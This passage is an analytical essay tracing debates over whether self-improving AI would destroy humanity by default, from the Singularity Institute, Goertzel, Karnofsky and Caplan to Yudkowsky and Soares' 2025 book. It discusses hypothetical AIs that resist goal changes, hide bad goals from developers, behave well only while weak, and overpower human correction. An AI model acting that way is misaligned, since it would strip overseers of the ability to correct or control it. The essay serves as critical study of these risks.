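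Outsiders can't check the 80 percent figure, because Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public version, including the evidence METR found most convincing. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, pointed out that Anthropic commissioned the report, which appeared shortly before the company planned to sell shares to the public. A company has an interest in telling investors that its product is accelerating. But Anthropic also has a reason not to want this finding, which brings it closer to a threshold at which it has promised stricter precautions.

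Some skeptics attribute Anthropic's progress to its spending on computing power, which has grown even faster, according to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at Anthropic's rival OpenAI. METR considered and rejected that explanation, according to 80,000 Hours. The redactions make it hard for anyone else to settle the disagreement. Hyperdimensional also quotes a filing in which Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

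*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a possibility that fits neither side of the 2008 debate. In its model, improvements that organizations share can make AI research overall self-amplifying even when no single organization's research is. Hanson was right that sharing stops one project from getting far ahead, but in this model it can also speed up everyone, so the world could have many evenly matched AI companies and still have too little time to correct their mistakes. The model also allows self-amplification to begin before anyone can see progress accelerating, which is a problem for Hibbard's plan to regulate once machines become impressive.

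People can still step in. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, wrote in its November 2026 *Technical primer* that people still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue. It warned that if progress sped up, people might not be able to measure what AI systems can do, assess their risks and test safeguards quickly enough, though it also saw reasons why progress might slow down. Anthropic had at least three internal models better than anything it had released, so the public Hibbard was counting on could not have tried them. METR could study them, but because the pace had doubled, as much progress took place during its 11-week inspection as would have in 22 weeks a year earlier.

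## The claim that destruction is the default outcome

The Singularity Institute and many of its supporters came to believe that a self-improving AI would destroy humanity "by default". People used the phrase in at least three senses, and an argument for one may not support the others.

### Three meanings of "by default"

"By default" can describe what happens if nobody works on the AI's goals. The AI that insists on painting cars green is an example, because it resists correction only if its builders never planned for correction. Such a claim leaves open how likely builders are to neglect the problem.

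The claim can also be about most possible minds. A mind could pursue almost any goal, and very few goals leave room for people, so a mind picked at random would probably be dangerous. Or the claim can be a forecast of what will probably happen, given who is likely to build AI, what methods they use and how rushed they are.

Bridges are an example of why the difference matters. Most possible arrangements of steel and concrete could not hold up a truck, and a bridge would probably collapse if its designers ignored the weight of traffic. But almost every bridge stands, because engineers know how to calculate loads and are careful to do it. Anyone who forecasts disaster from AI has to show that its builders will lack either that knowledge or that care.

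The overall risk of disaster depends on how likely the builders are to be careful, as well as on how dangerous neglect is. Suppose an AI causes disaster 90 percent of the time if its builders neglect its goals and 20 percent of the time if they work hard on them. If the first builders have an 80 percent chance of being careful, the overall risk is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 90 = 34 percent. If they have only a 20 percent chance, it is 76 percent.

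### How the Institute's estimate changed

In May 2001 the Institute thought neglect of Friendliness would be dangerous but easy to avoid. It wrote in *What is Friendly AI?* that the effort needed to make an AI Friendly was "small relative to the effort needed to create AI in the first place". It also believed that people could build a true AI within ten years, though it admitted that this was not a cautious estimate. It therefore wanted work on Friendliness to begin at once.

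Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told *Wired* that spring that he was not concerned about whether AI would be friendly, because he thought building a reasonably intelligent system would be so hard that making it friendly would be fairly simple by comparison. The Institute's estimate of the relative difficulty was much the same, but it disagreed with Halevy about whether anyone needed to start working on friendliness yet.

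Shapira asked Goertzel about this period in a recent podcast debate, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*. Goertzel recalled that Yudkowsky visited Webmind to tell the company to stop what it was doing, and that he worried less about extinction then because "he thought he and only he knew how to build the thing". This is an opponent's memory from more than twenty years later. If it is accurate, Yudkowsky already expected other people's AIs to be dangerous and later lost confidence in his own.

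Yudkowsky had lost most of that confidence by 2006, when he told Hibbard that *Creating Friendly AI* was an example of what not to do. In December 2008 he told Hanson that the "default case of FOOM is an unFriendly AI", using the group's slang for a sudden rise in an AI's ability through self-improvement. *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008) deliberately lists his positions without defending them, but it describes how the default case would unfold.

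Researchers with shallow insights build an AI that can improve itself haphazardly. It makes changes that increase its ability, and some of them also alter its values. Eventually it becomes clever enough to change itself without altering its values, and whatever values it happens to have at that point become permanent.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI whose values would survive a billion changes to itself. If each change has a one-in-a-billion chance of corrupting those values, they have only a 37 percent chance of surviving. To raise that to 99 percent, the chance of corruption per change has to be about one in 100 billion. The task may be easier than this calculation implies, because an AI that wanted to keep its values would check its changes and undo the bad ones. The dangerous period is when the AI can rewrite itself but can't yet judge the results.

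When he called destruction the default in 2008, he was describing what would happen if builders neglected the danger and also predicting how they would behave. He thought good intentions were common and easy to have, but that few researchers understood that one mistake could be fatal. His claim was about what would happen if an AI took off, not how likely a takeoff was.

The Institute's official account was milder. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues wrote that many AI designs might look safe at first but "could cause human extinction" if people developed them to the point of an intelligence explosion. They added that the Institute's job was not to predict whether the explosion would go well or badly, since intervening would be pointless if nothing could change the outcome.

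In the transcript of a conversation with Karnofsky (2011), Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who supported the Institute, put the probability "of us dying from an AGI disaster in double digits". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do the full range of intellectual work.) That could mean anything from 10 to 99 percent, and someone at the low end would have good reason to worry but still expect people to survive.

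### The argument in five premises

Yudkowsky and his colleagues spread their case over many papers and posts. Put together, it has five premises:

1. *Power.* Somebody will build an AI that becomes strong enough to overcome any human opposition.
2. *Stable goals.* An AI that strong will keep the goals it has and resist attempts to change them.
3. *Goals that omit people.* Those goals will give people's survival too little weight, or none.
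4. *Resource conflict.* The AI will be able to achieve more of its goals by using things that people need to live.
5. *No correction.* People will not notice and repair the goals while they still can.

If all five premises are true, people will probably die. Goal stability is the only one that would be good in other circumstances. Yudkowsky and colleagues illustrated it with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. An AI that wanted to protect people would refuse a similar change to its goals. Stable goals make the first powerful AI's values permanent, whether good or bad.

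Each premise can be likely while the conclusion is not. Suppose someone gives every premise an 80 percent chance and treats them as independent. The chance that all five are true is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 33 percent

To be 90 percent sure of the conclusion, that person would have to be about 98 percent sure of each premise.

The premises are unlikely to be independent, and treating them as if they were could make the estimate too high or too low. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that AI improves so fast that all five premises are true, and a 20 percent chance that it improves slowly and all five are false. Each premise still has an 80 percent chance of being true, but the chance of disaster is now also 80 percent. Speed could have roughly this effect, because if an AI gained power within days, nobody would have time to correct it.

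At the other extreme, suppose that exactly one of the five premises always fails, and that each is equally likely to fail. Each premise again has an 80 percent chance of being true, but disaster never happens. Something a little like this is possible, because the worse an AI's goals are, the more likely someone is to notice and repair them, unless the AI hides them. The same five estimates are therefore compatible with any risk from zero to 80 percent, and anyone who wants a useful figure has to estimate the probability of each premise on the assumption that the others are true.

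The 33 percent also leaves out other routes to disaster, such as an obedient AI whose owner orders it to kill people.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

Goertzel held the title of Director of Research at the Institute for a time. In 2008, the Institute and his company, Novamente, provided the first funding for OpenCog, his open-source project to build a general AI. In 2010, while still an adviser to the Institute, he wrote a blog post about his own AI work and received many hostile comments. One reader told him that going ahead without being 100 percent sure of safety amounted to "committing the Holocaust".

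On October 29, Goertzel (2010) published *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, a response to the view behind these comments. He defined the Scary Idea as the belief that building advanced AI without a provably safe design is "highly likely to lead to an involuntary end for the human race". The wording is his summary and is stronger than anything in the Institute's overview from that year.

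He complained that he had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for the idea, though he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He therefore reconstructed one from what he had heard and read:

- A mind that somebody picked at random from all possible minds would be very unlikely to be friendly to people.
- Human value is complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values would probably drift into having little respect for them.
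- A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AI reaches a certain level, and people will have little hope of stopping it.
- A hard takeoff will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist, unless it starts from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel agreed that the conclusion followed if all of this was true. He called the claim about random minds "reasonably plausible", though he wondered whether great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He rejected the idea that human value is fragile, arguing that it has changed throughout history and taken many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only after an AI had clearly shown the general intelligence of a very bright person, and he expected progress to that level to be fairly gradual. He said he had no strong sense of the odds of different outcomes from a hard takeoff.

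His argument about fragile value is the weakest of these. Human values have survived a great deal of change, but the people who changed them all had human brains and needed one another, so that history is poor evidence about a machine with neither constraint. His stronger points were that nobody knew the odds of a good outcome, and that showing something is possible does not show it is likely.

He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a real computer depends on the laws of physics, which physicists revise. Nobody knows how to turn "safety" into a precise mathematical goal. He also expected any intelligent system with limited computing power to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that might be provably safe, but it would need far too much computing power to build.

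One of his examples was an alien race waiting to eat us as soon as we reach an IQ of 333. No proof could rule this out, but the Institute was not asking for such a proof. Yudkowsky and colleagues distinguished between what happens in the world, which nobody can guarantee, and what an AI is trying to do. Someone who inspects the chess computer Deep Blue can't be sure it will beat Garry Kasparov, but may be able to see that it searches for winning positions. This distinction answers the alien example but not the harder objection, because Deep Blue's programmers could define a win exactly.

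Goertzel instead proposed building early AIs, such as artificial toddlers, laboratory helpers and robot maids, and studying their ethics along with their intelligence. Once experiments had produced a solid theory, humanity could decide together whether to build a superhuman AI, pause, or create an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technology. He also thought delay could do harm, since advanced AI might cure diseases, and joked that anyone who prevented it on speculative grounds was killing his grandmother. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AIs for destruction than about a sudden takeoff.

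The plan is sensible if early AIs are good evidence about later ones, but an AI may behave well only while it is weak, which was also Yudkowsky's objection to Hibbard. Goertzel also assumed that people would stop and choose together once they had a theory, but he wrote in the same essay that humanity would never voluntarily halt technological progress.

### Nobody picks a mind at random

Some readers, including a commenter on Caplan's 2016 blog post, have credited Goertzel with a simpler objection, that engineers do not pick AI designs at random. The commenter added that most random programs stop working long before they could endanger anyone. The objection does not appear in Goertzel's essay, but it is a good one. People write useful software every day even though almost every possible string of computer code is useless.

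Even if most possible minds are unfriendly, that doesn't show that the AI people build will probably be unfriendly. If 60 of every 100 designs that pass their builders' tests are friendly, a design that passes has a 40 percent chance of being unfriendly, no matter how many unfriendly designs the builders never considered.

But builders can select only for what they can observe. Software usually works because programmers can easily see a crash and try again. A flaw in an AI's goals may not show in any test, and the AI may prevent a second attempt. Yudkowsky and colleagues described the challenge of building an AI as "reaching into the enormous design space of possible minds" and selecting one that prefers to be Friendly, not as drawing one at random. They argued that nobody yet knew how to make that selection.

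### Asking for the numbers

Three days after Goertzel's essay appeared, a LessWrong member asked the Institute to set out its reasoning mathematically. *What I would like the SIAI to publish* (2010) called for probabilities, a comparison with other risks, and a way for skeptics to insert their own estimates. Goertzel predicted in the comments that a formal argument would leave the range of possible risk too wide to support either the Scary Idea or complacency.

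One commenter replied that Goertzel had misunderstood the position, which was that an AI without a proof of Friendliness might destroy humanity, not that it almost certainly would. The commenter argued that good engineers plan for the worst, and that with about 6.5 billion people alive, even a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone was equivalent to killing 6.5 million. Another member answered that the multiplication "works both ways". If the same AI had a 0.2 percent chance of saving everyone from some other disaster, leaving it off would be deadlier.

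People who make this defense are no longer claiming that disaster is likely. Even a small risk of extinction justifies expensive precautions, but people who think the risk is 0.1 percent should not say that destruction is the default outcome. In the same discussion, someone recalled that Bostrom had put the risk near 20 percent if people developed AI by 2100. At that estimate, AI would be extremely dangerous, but survival would still be four times as likely as extinction.

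Another commenter suggested that the two sides pictured different people building the AI. AI researchers face hard problems every day, so they expect success to require something like the Manhattan Project, which could afford plenty of safety work. The Institute worried about a few people in a basement who stumbled on the last missing insight. So far the leading AI projects have looked much more like the Manhattan Project, though a large budget does not guarantee spending on safety.

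Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) resumed the argument in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*, when Luke Muehlhauser was the Institute's executive director. They began with what they had in common, including the beliefs that involuntary death is bad and that humanity is on a risky course.

### If Friendliness takes longer than AI

Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, had raised a different problem in September 2008. In a comment on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that Yudkowsky seemed to want a very robust solution to Friendliness before anyone built a powerful AI. Legg thought that people who worked on Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. He also expected that solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that waited for the solution would probably not finish first.

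Vladimir Nesov, another reader, replied that there was no point in arriving sooner unless the plan led to a good outcome. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness, or "Do the right thing", was the whole machine rather than a part that someone could add to a finished AI. He described research on Friendliness as research on AI with the unstable designs ruled out. He added that other researchers wanted to go ahead without understanding even the basic problems he had already found, which looked to him like "automatic killers".

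Legg was unconvinced. He wrote that the Institute was one small group among many, attempting a harder problem with fewer of the available methods, so its work was unlikely to affect the future. One reader concluded from this, "then we're all doomed."

Legg meant to criticize the Institute's strategy, but if his forecast is right, disaster is more likely. If solving Friendliness takes longer than building AI, the people who build the first powerful AI will not have solved Friendliness. He was right that others would take the lead, since DeepMind became one of the main AI companies and the Institute never built an AI. He hoped people would learn how to make AI safe by working on real designs, but they would have to learn enough before the designs became dangerous.

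### Karnofsky's tools

Holden Karnofsky helped run GiveWell, which evaluates charities for donors. In May 2012, his *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* explained why GiveWell would not recommend the Institute (Karnofsky, 2012). He took the subject seriously. An earlier post on the GiveWell blog had accepted that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides" and called it a shame that many people laughed off the discussion.

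One of his objections was more pessimistic than the Institute's own view. He imagined that the Institute had built a superintelligence, developed what it considered an airtight argument that the AI was Friendly, and had 100 of the world's best-qualified people check the argument. He still put the chance of disaster above 90 percent. The argument could contain an error, its definition of safety could be wrong, or the AI could have a faulty picture of the world that did no harm until the AI began to change things. Cryptographers have had decades of practice at proving systems secure and still make such mistakes. He argued that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

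He thought a safer kind of AI was possible and that the Institute had ignored it. Google Maps compares routes, gives each one a score and displays the best. It does not drive the car, and it has no reason to trick anyone into taking its route. Karnofsky called such a program a tool and contrasted it with an agent:

- A tool calculates which action would best achieve some result, then explains its answer to a person.
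- An agent makes the same calculation, then carries out the action.

Practically all software worked as a tool, so Karnofsky thought this "ought to be our default picture" of advanced AI as well. People could even use a very intelligent tool to help them solve Friendliness. He feared the Institute might be increasing the danger by encouraging people to think about agents.

The distinction is useful, but it protects people only if they understand the tool's advice. Suppose a tool proposes a 10,000-step plan for curing cancer, and one step would release a deadly virus. Scientists who follow the plan may die even though the tool has no goal of hurting anyone. A programmer can also easily turn a tool into an agent by sending its answers to a program that acts on them.

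Karnofsky expected this objection. He replied that anyone reckless enough to release an agent in a race for power would not bother with a theory of Friendliness either, so the remedy was security against such people. The default he predicted held for the first popular chatbots, which mostly gave answers for people to read. It did not last, because AI companies then used the same technology to build agents openly for customers who wanted software to do the work and not just describe it.

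Muehlhauser read a draft of the critique and generally agreed that its complaints were either correct or "not addressed by SI in clear argumentative writing". In *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute*, he still defended the Institute as a good use of donors' money. His concession supports Goertzel's complaint two years earlier that nobody had published a clear argument.

### Caplan and the unkind machine

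In 2016 Yudkowsky reduced his case to four statements and asked Caplan which of them he denied. Caplan agreed that a machine could kill people without hating them, but rejected the prediction of a rapid rise in ability, saying Hanson had won that debate. He also thought "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no person or species is automatically nice.

Instead of the claim that destruction is the default, Caplan proposed saying that AIs have "a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice". He accepted this only because he thought governments would build such AIs on purpose, which he found no scarier than the unpleasant governments that already exist. A reader pointed out that Caplan had just agreed a machine could be deadly without anyone intending it, so the danger did not require a malicious government.

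Caplan's position is consistent if no AI ever becomes much stronger than its rivals. An unkind person of ordinary ability is usually manageable, and an unkind AI might be too. His correction to the wording is also fair, because we can't infer how often people will fail to build kindness in from the fact that it isn't automatic. However, he offered little evidence for his doubts about AI's ability. He wrote that he would be grateful to see self-driving cars within ten years, and driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up.

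Another reader gave each of Yudkowsky's four statements even odds, multiplied them to get about 6 percent, and concluded there was probably nothing to worry about. The arithmetic is right if the statements are independent, but a 6 percent chance of extinction would be a very large risk.

Yudkowsky added his own prediction in the comments, writing that he would be "pretty shocked" if life was still continuing as usual two years after an AI became able to pass as human in a strict one-hour test covering every ability that a conversation can examine. Chatbots can now converse for an hour on almost any subject, but that is an easier standard than his.

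### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

By September 2025, when he and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky no longer thought that careful builders were much safer than careless ones. The title refers to anyone who builds a superintelligence with methods like today's. In the earlier example, careful work reduced the risk from 90 percent to 20. If the book is right, such work would hardly reduce the risk, and the remedy is for everyone to stop trying to build superintelligence.

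The philosopher William MacAskill objected that the book treats misalignment and catastrophic misalignment as the same thing. He argued that an AI whose values don't exactly match ours could still leave us alive if it cared enough about people to spare them the little they need. He also thought the book relied too much on a comparison with how evolution shaped human desires, because AI developers, unlike evolution, can examine the results and try again. The book's defenders can reply that developers see only an AI's behavior, and that they can try again only until the AI is strong enough to resist.

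Goertzel published a response called "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong". In his debate with Shapira, he agreed that a superintelligence could kill everyone and said that even a less intelligent AI could do it if someone connected it to the world's weapons. He called the orthogonality thesis, that any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal, "dishonest and misleading". Still, he said he had tried to convince himself that a superintelligence would probably become compassionate even if it started out nasty, and had not "quite managed to yet". He had been similarly unsure in 2010. He and Yudkowsky agree about much of the danger and differ mainly over which outcome to expect under uncertainty.

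In January 2026 Yudkowsky debated three other regulars of the old Extropians list: Max More, Natasha Vita-More and Anders Sandberg. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026) reported the discussion, and its author places himself in the "hardline pro-AI camp". Yudkowsky said that nobody can inspect the inner workings of today's language models. He now believes that a superintelligence built this way would certainly cause extinction, and he regards Friendly AI as a failed project. He proposed a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centers in countries that broke it.

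More answered that everyone is already dying of old age, and that AI might prevent it. This reply is weaker if the risk of extinction is large. About 60 million people die each year, so even if AI would have ended death immediately, a ten-year delay would cause at most 600 million deaths, or about 7.5 percent of the people now alive. If ten years of work reduced the chance of extinction by more than 7.5 percentage points, waiting would save more lives, even without counting people not yet born.

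Other participants preferred several imperfect safeguards to a single perfect one. If three independent safeguards each stop 90 percent of failures, only one failure in a thousand gets through. This works well against accidents but less well against an intelligent opponent, which would look for a way past all three.

### From designed machines to trained ones

Most of the early arguments were about a machine whose programmers wrote its goals. Developers now train a neural network on huge amounts of text and then reward the answers they prefer. If the model has goals, they develop during training. This change affects some of the arguments' premises more than others.

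| Premise | AI that people design | AI that people train |
|---|---|---|
| Power | The AI rewrites its own program | AI helps researchers train its successors in large data centers |
| Stable goals | The AI protects an explicit supergoal | Goals may be unclear and vary with the situation |
| Goals that omit people | Programmers leave people out or define their good wrongly | The model learns a great deal about people, but may not care about them |
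| Resource conflict | Many goals would benefit from more resources | The same |
| No correction | Programmers can read the goals but may have only hours to act | Developers can retrain the model but can't simply read its goals |

The premise about goals has changed most. AI developers no longer work much like the mathematician who asks for a proof and forgets to mention people. They train their models on text that includes millions of descriptions of what people value, and they also train them to be helpful. Disaster from simple neglect is therefore less likely than it seemed in 2001. But a model can represent what people value without having goals that match, and developers can't directly check whether training produced those goals.

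Goal stability is also less certain. A trained model may have no single goal to preserve, and people can change its behavior with fairly little further training. This makes the model easier to correct while it is weak, but it also makes good behavior easier to undo, as the experiments on insecure code showed.

The black-box problem helps explain why Yudkowsky gave up on Friendly AI, but it can't explain all of his pessimism, because he was already calling an unFriendly AI the default case in 2008, several years before neural networks came to dominate the field. At that time he feared that researchers would write a machine's goals without understanding them well enough, whereas he now fears that they can't write the goals at all.

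His claim that nobody can inspect a language model is too strong, since researchers can record a model's internal activity and use it to partly predict the model's behavior. In 2001 he expected programmers to search an AI's flight recorder for the moment it decided to deceive them, and researchers are still far from that. A developer who retrains a misbehaving model today can test whether it behaves better, but can't yet confirm that the goal behind the misbehavior is gone.
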